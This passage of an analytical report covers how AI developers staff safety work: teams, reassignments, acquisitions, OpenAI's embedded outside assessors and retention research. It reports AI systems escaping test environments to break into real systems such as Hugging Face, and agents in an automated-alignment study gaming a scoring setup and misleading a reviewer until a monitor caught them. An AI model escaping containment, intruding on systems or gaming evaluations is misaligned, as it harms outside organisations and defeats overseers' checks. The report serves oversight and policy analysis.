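Many of the team's members stayed. Joshua Batson, Adam Jermyn and Jack Lindsey all contributed to the 2024 updates and were still publishing with the team a year later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). An Anthropic job posting from January 2026 still lists Olah as research lead. A few months later, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* described the team as "actively growing" and looking for researchers and engineers, though the team had no manager vacancy at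 the time. The advertised salary for the manager role was $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

The team's funding is harder to trace than its people because it comes out of Anthropic's general budget. Investors put $124 million into the company in 2021 and $580 million in 2022, and sales of Claude later brought in far more. At the salaries Anthropic advertised for interpretability researchers in 2025, a team of 17 would cost roughly $5 million to $10 million a year, excluding shares and computing power. Anthropic could afford that even in its early years. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic never promised its team a fixed share of computing power, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers got what they asked for.

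A likely explanation for the two teams' different outcomes is that Olah kept his post and the support of his chief executive, Amodei, while Sutskever had tried to remove the executive whose support he needed. Amodei argued publicly in 2025 that interpretability was urgent, and set a goal of using it to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. Size and seniority explain the difference less well, because Superalignment was slightly larger in 2024 and a company co-founder led each team.

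Nearly everything known about Anthropic's interpretability team comes from the company's papers and job postings, where a dispute over chips would not appear. The public learned of Superalignment's chip shortage only when people left and talked to journalists. Anthropic's team has clearly lasted and grown, but it could have had smaller disputes of the same kind.

### Moving product engineers to security

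A developer can build a team much faster by reassigning existing employees. Starting in early April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also switched from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

The move began before Anthropic knew of any break-ins by its own models at other organisations, although Fortune (2026) mentions it in an article about how Anthropic and OpenAI responded to such break-ins. Anthropic made the move because well-resourced attackers might want to steal Mythos, its staff were using far more autonomous agents, and it was adding computer systems faster than its security team could protect them.

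Each group had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers spent an average of three months on this work, they contributed nearly 40 person-years. Anthropic could hardly have hired and trained 150 security engineers in that time. The people it moved already knew its systems, so they could start on practical tasks such as blocking outgoing internet traffic by default and reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights.

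This approach works best when the company can specify the job in advance. It can test whether a computing cluster blocks outgoing traffic, but would struggle to define a similar test for an explanation of why a model deceives people. The engineers were also on loan, so a much smaller permanent staff has to maintain what they built after they return, although some product teams now have a member who understands security better.

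On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside organisation ran the test environment, which had internet access by mistake. Anthropic admitted that its programme had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of Congress. Anthropic began checking its transcripts only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure, so nobody was checking them for most of the time that 150 extra people were improving its security.

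The company's alignment researchers had not warned of the problem either. Anthropic later conceded that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, such as a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

### Automated researchers as a substitute for hiring

Anthropic is also studying whether AI agents can do some of the work it would otherwise hire people for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents that look for ways to correct bad behaviour in other models. Chen did the work as an Anthropic fellow, and Kirchner is the same researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. They chose ten alignment failures that existing benchmarks can measure:

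| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when someone disguises it |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in data or in a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says something under pressure that conflicts with what it believes |
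| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

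For each failure, four agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. A separate copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's questions or copying answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the scores and build on each other's methods.

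The score measures how much of the gap to perfect performance a method closes:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model answers honestly 40 per cent of the time before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The researchers measured each failure on three to five benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

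The agents found a method that worked for every failure, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

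Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could test and improve their ideas and the humans could not. The agents' reported result is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well partly by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while also preserving the model's other abilities. With even one trial, a researcher might have noticed such a problem and corrected it.

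Anthropic's most striking figures are for deception, where the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and six people's proposals closed an average of 20 per cent. However, Anthropic also says that the agents' best method performed 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which suggests that the best human closed about two-thirds of the gap or slightly more, without any trial runs.

The difference in total cost is also smaller than the difference in hourly rates. One agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost $960, excluding chips, compared with $1,200 for one human working for eight hours. For similar money, though, the agents delivered many tested methods, compared with one untested idea from the human.

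The researchers compared 30 runs that began with one of the human proposals with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found no clear difference in the results. This is evidence against the hope that a few experts could greatly improve the agents' work by suggesting what to pursue, at least on problems with an established literature.

A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents tried to mislead the reviewer or imitate the benchmark's format. None of these attempts became a reported result. The agents mostly revealed their intentions in their written reasoning, and a future model that concealed them would be harder to catch.

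In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 per cent of the gap using only about 2,400 training examples. The released model had closed 72 per cent. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only these ten failures, while Anthropic's full procedure has to deal with many others.

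Chen, Wen and Kirchner first titled their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better. The agents need a benchmark to improve on, and there is no benchmark for a failure that people haven't noticed yet.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, explains why this limit matters. Much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, such as whether a collection of test results shows that a new model is safe. Even without intending to deceive anyone, an automated researcher might produce a persuasive safety case with a systematic error that neither people nor other agents notice. The company would then release a misaligned model with more confidence than if it had done no research. Chen and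 colleagues accept this concern, and deliberately chose problems where a benchmark can measure whether a method works.

For now, a developer could use automated researchers to replace some of the people who run experiments on known problems, but it would still need experienced staff to discover new failures and decide how to measure them. It would also need computing power. In the main experiments, 150 attempts at one failure took only about 75 hours on a single chip because the models were small. Repeating that search on a frontier model would take far more computing power, and a team whose requests for chips are routinely refused, as Superalignment's were, could not do it however many agents it had.

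## Why a developer buys, hires, builds or contracts

Developers seldom explain why they bought a safety company instead of contracting with it, or why they hired from outside instead of training their own engineers. Observers have to infer the reasons from what a developer does before and after the acquisition or hire.

### The incentives and how to recognise them

After an incident, speed matters more than price. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a software company, and OpenAI needed to find out why. A developer can't complete an acquisition or train a new team in a few days, but it can reassign its own staff, as Anthropic did with its 150 product engineers, or bring in outsiders under contract. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, examine its internal records. Mother Jones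 reports that the three researchers had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. Timing is the best evidence that a developer was in a hurry, especially if the newcomers' first task is to work on the incident.

When only a few people can do the work, a developer may need to take on a whole group. In 2024, a rival of Anthropic that wanted 15 interpretability researchers would have had to recruit nearly a third of the field, much of which already worked for Anthropic. Such scarcity favours buying a company or hiring its team, unless the developer can wait a year or two for newcomers to learn. If a buyer pays far more per employee than the start-up's sales could justify and then closes the product, it was probably paying for the staff.

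A developer might also want a technique that its rivals can't use. This motive makes more sense for interpretability, which can improve a product as well as make it safer, than for most safety tests, which are worth sharing because an accident at one company can bring regulation on all of them. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up in San Francisco, has retrained models by altering selected parts of their inner workings, which reduced hallucinations. A developer that wants exclusive use has reason to buy the start-up, take an exclusive licence or build the technique itself. If exclusivity was the motive for a purchase, the acquired start-up stops serving other developers and its researchers publish less, while the buyer keeps using the technique internally.

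A developer also has reason to buy a company when it plans to sell that company's tool, because it needs the right to change the tool and people to support it. OpenAI's plan to build Promptfoo into its platform for business agents is the clearest example. To judge whether product sales motivated a purchase, it helps to look at which department the new staff join and whether the developer's reports on its own models mention the tool.

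Laws and public commitments can favour different routes depending on their wording. A duty to test every model before release is a good reason to build a permanent team. A promise of independent assessment is a reason to sign a contract, since an assessor that belongs to the developer is not independent. OpenAI made such a promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One can judge how much a commitment matters to a developer by comparing its wording with the contract that follows, because a developer that only wants to comply will pay for no more than the text requires.

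A developer concerned about its reputation has reason to choose help that the public will notice, such as a famous recruit or a respected nonprofit. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI announced four outside assessors at about the same time. It had said on 9 October that it was already finalising the contracts, so the lawsuit does not appear to have prompted them. An announcement reads much the same whether a company cares about safety or only about its image. The company's motive is more likely to show later, when an assessor finds something embarrassing and the company decides how much of it to make public.

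Finally, a developer can buy a supplier to keep it from competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI probably lost an outside tester when Meta hired Virtue AI's founders, although there is no evidence that Meta intended this. To keep a supplier from competitors, a developer has to buy it or hire most of its team, because an ordinary contract leaves the supplier free to work for others. This motive is the hardest to prove. A buyer that pays a high price and then neglects what it bought may have wanted only to keep it from rivals, or it may have integrated the team badly. Internal documents could settle the question, but usually only a court or a competition authority can demand them.

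### When a sale is possible

However much a developer wants to buy, a sale is possible only if the technology is worth more to the buyer than the start-up is worth independently. If B is the most the buyer would pay and S is the least the owners would accept, the condition is

B > S

and the price will fall somewhere between the two.

B is usually less than the full value of the technology to the buyer, because the buyer could get part of that value in another way:

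B = value of owning the start-up − net value of the best alternative

A good contract with a company makes a developer less likely to buy it. Suppose owning an interpretability company would be worth $7 billion to a developer, and a contract with it would be worth $3 billion after fees. The developer should pay no more than the difference, $4 billion, to own it.

S depends on what the owners expect to earn if they don't sell, which can be a lot if many developers need the same service. For example, five developers might each pay fees that bring a start-up $1 billion in profit over the coming years, making it worth about $5 billion. If one of them buys it, the other four will probably leave, as OpenAI and Google left Scale AI after Meta took nearly half of it. The buyer would then save its own fees but lose the other $4 billion. For the purchase to be worthwhile, it would have to gain more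 than that from closer cooperation, exclusive use or its rivals' difficulties.

The $5 billion is only a forecast. The developers might build their own teams, or the method might fail on larger models. If the owners think they have only an even chance of earning the fees, the start-up is worth $2.5 billion to them and a sale becomes much easier. Founders may be more tempted by a guaranteed price than their investors are, because a founder often has most of her wealth in one company, while a venture capital fund holds shares in dozens and can wait for a very large return.

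An owner who thinks every developer should have access to a safety method might also refuse to sell, even for more money than the company could ever earn. In the formula, S rises by whatever the owner would give up for that principle. S can also fall if a founder thinks she could do more good inside a developer, with access to its unreleased models. METR and Transluce, which studies how AI models behave, are nonprofits and have no shareholders who could sell them, so a developer that wants their skills has to sign a contract or recruit their staff.

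### The talks between OpenAI and Goodfire

In February 2026 Goodfire raised money at a valuation of $1.25 billion. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) gives the amount raised as $125 million in its headline but $150 million in its text. Goodfire did not depend entirely on AI developers, since it also worked with the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute. It had also found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model that another partner, Prima Mente, had trained on biological data.

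On 16 November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Over the summer, OpenAI's staff had been trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI, and its leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, a senior OpenAI executive suggested either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. That price was over four times Goodfire's February valuation and nearly 60 times Promptfoo's last reported valuation.

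Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Cammarata had worked on Chris Olah's Circuits project at OpenAI, so if OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it would have been paying partly to get him back. A job offer would have been far cheaper, so Altman probably also wanted the rest of the team and its software, or had reason to think Cammarata would not come alone.

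Anthropic already had a small stake in Goodfire from a $1 million investment in 2025, its first direct investment in another start-up. Dario Amodei presented the investment as a sign of how much Anthropic valued interpretability. At the February valuation, $1 million would buy less than 0.1% of the company. Even if Anthropic got a better price in 2025, its stake would not normally be large enough to block a sale. There is no report that Anthropic tried to block one, or that OpenAI wanted to take Goodfire away from it.

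The two sides did not agree on a purchase. According to IT之家's account of the report, Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run. This is the case of a supplier with many possible customers, and here S was apparently above $5 billion. Refusing was risky, because investors who had bought shares in February could have quadrupled their money within months. The managers might also have been holding out for a higher bid. The reported reason is commercial. Mission might have been a further reason, but there is no evidence of it.

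The contract that Goodfire later signed with OpenAI and the February valuation are both public. The evidence for the talks, the price and the reasons for the refusal comes from The Information's unnamed sources. They describe a proposal, and it is unclear whether OpenAI ever made a formal offer.

OpenAI bought an AI security company and no interpretability company, but if the report is accurate, it seems to have been willing to pay far more for an interpretability company. The timing suggests that the summer's incidents were the trigger, and Altman's interest in a particular researcher suggests that the expertise is scarce.

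### From Altman's pledge to four contracts

OpenAI got part of what it wanted from Goodfire through a programme of embedded assessments, which grew out of a broader promise. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Altman said on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. He promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

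That would have been a large change. AI companies had usually called in outside assessors shortly before a model's launch. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, for example, it sent requests to the model over the internet through an API. OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual safeguards and let it read the model's unedited reasoning. But METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

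Ten days after the pledge, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. The principles gave OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors made them public, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. OpenAI denied punishing the three for raising concerns and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors, according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends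 firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four participants, each with a different task.

Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use at OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will receive material including relevant code and data and the results of training runs. Apollo can also query versions of a model saved during training.

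METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire's researchers will use their company's software to monitor models' internals during training and trace unwanted behaviour to its cause. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some. The newsletter thezvi said this looked much like ordinary contract work.

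### The terms compared with the pledge

Apollo and Transluce disclosed their terms in the most detail. The table compares those terms with an ordinary employee's position, the standard Altman chose.

| | Ordinary employee | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No fixed end | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Models and records | Whatever the job requires | Agreed models and periods, with relevant code, data and training results | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents |
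| Conversations | Any colleague, in person or on Slack | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
| Publication | With the employer's permission | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions | One report, after redactions, with nothing on internal-only models |
| OpenAI's control over access | Set by role and manager | Can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Approves each assessor and decides on requests for more access |

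Altman's phrase was vague, like OpenAI's earlier pledge to the Superalignment team. Employees of a large company can't open every file either, but even a modest reading of "employee-like" would include the freedom to talk to colleagues and read their messages. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the organization's access as neither "employee-level" nor "employee-like".

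The assessors are freer than employees to publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data from Apollo, or ask it to redact a finding, merely because the information was unfavourable. But OpenAI can still demand that Apollo remove confidential evidence. Apollo might then have to report that a safeguard failed without showing how it knows, though it can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

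The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the contract) or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and describe how the refusal limited its work.

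Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model, even if the model is dangerous and OpenAI uses it for a year without ever releasing it. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the unredacted report. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

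Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing, equipment and office space. Transluce will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which may be the most useful term for outsiders. The terms of the contracts OpenAI was using a year earlier were themselves confidential.

### Objections and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, thinks the assessments are much too narrow. She told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her on why conversations matter: "They help you find your blind spots." Assessors who see only the information they request may never learn what else they need.

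The dismissals in October strengthen this objection. Whatever the three researchers did, OpenAI's other employees now know that colleagues who worked closely with outside assessors lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information. Even an approved employee may be careful about what she tells Apollo. Korbak described Altman's pledge as "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after such a public commitment. Both men have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their point about access.

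Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each one different terms. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including internal incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. It wrote that evaluators would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

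Another gap is that no assessor has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Thezvi considers such checks the main purpose of these evaluators. A company could have excellent alignment tests, pass all four assessments, and still launch a model after ignoring the test results.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Gaby Raila, a company spokeswoman, said OpenAI would share what it learned to help establish good practice across the industry. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

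Some caution is reasonable, because a company's Slack messages may contain product plans, customer information and private matters unrelated to safety. Goodfire has Anthropic as an investor and hopes to sell its services to several developers, so OpenAI has an obvious reason to limit what Goodfire's staff can read. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because METR had published its proposal a month earlier and Transluce will document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI could have adopted more of what the assessors asked for without waiting for an industry agreement.

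Thezvi welcomed the programme anyway, because the four partners are credible and no law forced OpenAI to invite them. Thezvi also pointed out that OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. The Accord requires only independent assessment of safety controls, which the four contracts may well satisfy. The contracts don't provide employee-like access, as even Transluce agrees, so the remaining disagreement is whether OpenAI intends to go further.

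The next contracts should make this clearer. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. If OpenAI follows through and also agrees on the broader study with METR, its description of a "first phase" will look accurate. If neither happens, Korbak will probably have been right. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* says that the idea of embedding assessors began at Anthropic but that OpenAI seems to be the first to put it into practice.

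### What remains when a contract ends

After the assessors leave, the developer keeps their reports, any code it has the right to use, and whatever its own staff learned from working with them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its earlier contracts with assessors. Under these contracts, the assessors' work was OpenAI's confidential information. Assessors could use it for non-commercial research, but needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality duties ended after two years, although trade secrets stayed protected for longer. The 2026 contracts give assessors more freedom to publish, and may also differ on the other terms.

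A contract can permanently improve a developer's methods. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to estimate what a malicious user could achieve, so it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its method over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response and published which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected the others. OpenAI's staff could reuse the improved procedure after the reviewers left.

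Transluce's review might have a similar effect. If it finds that OpenAI's tests miss a certain kind of deception, OpenAI's researchers can write a better test and run it on every later model. But they will have to keep updating that test without Transluce, and Transluce's report can describe the gap much more easily than it can convey the experience that led its staff to look there.

Goodfire's contract is riskier in this respect because OpenAI's researchers will rely on software that OpenAI doesn't own. If Goodfire's staff do all the analysis and then leave, OpenAI will have explanations of past training runs but little ability to explain new ones. It would keep more of that ability if its own researchers learned to use the software and OpenAI continued to pay for it. OpenAI's interpretability research should help its researchers learn what Goodfire knows.

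From a contract, the developer also learns whether it wants to buy the supplier or hire some of its staff. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually means a wait before someone can move between an assessor and the company it assessed. Such a wait protects independence but makes a contract less useful as a trial before hiring. OpenAI could still buy Goodfire. If Goodfire's researchers find the cause of a serious failure during one of OpenAI's training runs, OpenAI will have more reason to buy the company. Other developers will also want its help more, so its owners might ask for much more than $5 billion.

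## Whether the people stay

Frontier developers don't publish how many of their acquired safety staff are still there a year or two later. The closest substitute is research on technology start-ups in general, especially *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (2024) by J. Daniel Kim, a management professor at the Wharton School. Kim found that people who join a firm because it bought their start-up leave at significantly higher rates than people the firm hired in the usual way.

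### Kim's comparison of acquired and hired staff

Kim used US Census Bureau records that link workers to their employers quarter by quarter and cover about 95 per cent of private-sector jobs. He found about 3,700 high-tech companies less than ten years old that another firm bought between 1990 and 2011. He left out the founders, who usually have a say in a sale, and anyone who worked for the buyer for less than two quarters. People the buyer turned away immediately therefore don't count as departures.

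He matched the rest by earnings, age and gender with people the same buyer had hired in the same year. For example, he would compare an acquired 35-year-old woman earning $60,000 with women of about her age and pay who had applied to the buyer and been hired. After matching, he had roughly 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million regular hires.

The detailed results come from Kim's January 2020 draft, *Organizational Mismatch*. The table gives the share of each group that had left.

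| Years after the deal | Regular hires | Acquired staff | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7 |
| Two | 35.0% | 48.6% | 13.6 |
| Three | 51.7% | 60.7% | 9.0 |

Kim counts someone acquired in 2005 as gone after one year if the buyer paid them nothing in 2006. A third of the acquired staff had therefore left before the calendar year of the deal ended.

These figures changed little between drafts. Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, an article about an early version, gives first-year losses of 33 and 12 per cent, and the 2020 draft gives 34 and 12 per cent before matching. The sample changed more. Somers reports 4,000 deals and 350,000 acquired employees, while the 2020 draft uses a smaller sample. A later article by Kim, which Ballard (2024) summarises in *Who leaves or stays after a start-up is acquired?*, also uses the smaller sample.

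Somers also reports that acquired workers were 15 per cent more likely, in relative terms, to leave over three years. In the matched figures, the gap was nine percentage points, or a relative difference of about 17 per cent (60.7 ÷ 51.7).

The gap in departures narrows after the first year. Among employees still there at that point, 42 per cent of acquired staff left in the next two years, compared with 46 per cent of regular hires. Acquired staff who get through the first year are therefore, if anything, slightly more likely to stay than regular hires who do the same. Kim attributes this to people finding out quickly whether they suit the new employer, so that those who are a poor fit leave early.

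### The effect of having no choice

Kim thinks the main reason for the difference is that regular hires chose to work for the buyer, while most acquired staff did not. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he gave the example of an online fashion start-up whose employees learn that Walmart has bought the company and that they have to move to Arkansas. Some of them might have stayed if Amazon, another possible buyer, had bought it instead.

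If Kim is right, departures should be highest when the buyer is very different from the start-up. To test this, he measured how entrepreneurial each firm was by looking at where its former employees had gone. If most people who left a firm before the deal moved to other young companies, the firm probably attracted people who like start-ups. He called a deal a mismatch when the start-up scored higher than its buyer. He also scored the previous employers of the regular hires, about half of whom had come from a firm that scored higher than the buyer.

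Mismatch raised departures among acquired staff by about eight percentage points in each of the three years. It made almost no difference among regular hires, presumably because they knew what kind of firm they were joining. Both groups faced the same sort of change, so this contrast is good evidence that the acquired staff's lack of choice matters.

The difference in how entrepreneurial the two firms are can't fully explain the departures, at least as Kim measures it. Acquired staff whose start-up was no more entrepreneurial than the buyer were still 17 percentage points more likely than regular hires to leave in the first year. By the third year, the gap for this group was about four points, too small to distinguish from zero.

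Safety researchers may have reasons to leave that Kim's measure doesn't capture. Someone who joined an independent testing firm because she distrusted frontier developers might resign if one bought the firm, even if the developer's culture were just as informal. Nobody has measured how common this is.

Buyers may instead have wanted the technology and dismissed the people. The Census records do not distinguish resignations from dismissals, so Kim checked indirectly. If buyers wanted the technology, they should have shed more staff from start-ups with patents than from those without, but he found no meaningful difference. Acquired staff who left were also not noticeably more likely than other leavers to become unemployed. Neither check is conclusive, because a start-up can have valuable code without a patent, and a good engineer who loses her job will usually find another quickly.

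The published version gives more attention to what makes people stay. Kim found a smaller gap for employees who had been at the start-up longer, for teams whose founders remained, and for start-ups that the buyer kept as separate units. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that a founder's departure has a stronger effect on employees who have worked with the founder for longer. This suggests that Anthropic has some cause for concern about Opaque, one of whose founders works for Google DeepMind. But the engineers who built Opaque's products may have become less attached to her since she stepped back.

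Members of a safety team may stay longer if it is kept as a separate unit, because less has changed for them. But Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity suggests that the rest of the firm will learn less from people it rarely works with.

Buyers seem to improve with practice. In Kim's 2020 draft, each earlier acquisition was associated with a reduction of about one percentage point in the extra departures that mismatch caused. Experienced buyers were better at keeping people after the deal, but no better at avoiding mismatched start-ups. OpenAI has bought more than a dozen companies since April 2025, but most of those deals are too recent for it to have learned much from how they turned out.

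Kim's sample also differs considerably from the staff of an AI safety start-up. Only about 6 per cent of the acquired companies were in software, the typical acquired worker earned around $56,000 a year, and the last deals took place in 2011. Interpretability researchers today have far more job offers, which should make it easier to leave, but they may also hold very valuable shares that make staying attractive. The direction of Kim's result probably carries over to AI companies, but the 33 per cent figure is a rough guide at best.

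### Evidence from career histories

Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, reached a similar result with different data. They combined two decades of data on acquisitions of venture-backed companies with more than 30 million CVs. For each acquired employee, they looked for a similar person whom the same buyer had hired directly in the same year. Stuart calls these pairs twins in an interview published as Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?* Both might be back-end developers with computer science degrees from leading universities and about 12 years of experience.

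Acquired employees were much more likely to leave than their matched counterparts. The difference was larger for senior people and those with advanced degrees, and departures were highest in important executive, technical and sales jobs. This is bad news for a developer that buys a safety start-up, because such companies consist largely of highly educated specialists.

CVs include job titles and degrees, which Kim's wage records lack, but people write their own CVs and may leave out a short job. The wage records don't have that problem. The two studies have different weaknesses but agree on the main point, so that finding is unlikely to result from an error in either dataset. However, both studies covered acqui-hires together with deals in which the buyer mainly wanted a product or customers and may have had little interest in keeping everyone.

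An older study of acqui-hires found much better retention. Chatterji and Patro collected roughly 100 cases from 2009 to 2013, according to an earlier draft of Kim's study, *Predictable Exodus* (2019). The buyer dropped the start-up's product in the vast majority of cases, yet about 90 per cent of the acquired engineers stayed for at least a year, close to the rate for Kim's regular hires. Buyers that want the engineers presumably choose them more carefully and pay them more to stay. But the sample is small, and public reports may favour deals that went well.

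Losing 10 to 33 per cent of staff in the first year would be unsurprising for an acquired company such as Promptfoo, which would mean two to eight of its 23 people.

Kim (2020), in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, found that an acquisition substantially increases the rate at which the acquired staff start companies, perhaps because the new owner isn't interested in their ideas. His best-known example is Hybritech, a San Diego biotech firm that the drug company Lilly bought in 1986. In *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Recruiting News Network, 2024), he recounts that most of Hybritech's senior managers soon left and that former employees founded several companies that competed with Lilly. If members of an acquired red team left to start a company, the buyer would lose them, but other developers might be able to buy the new company's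 services.

### Team hires and dismissals

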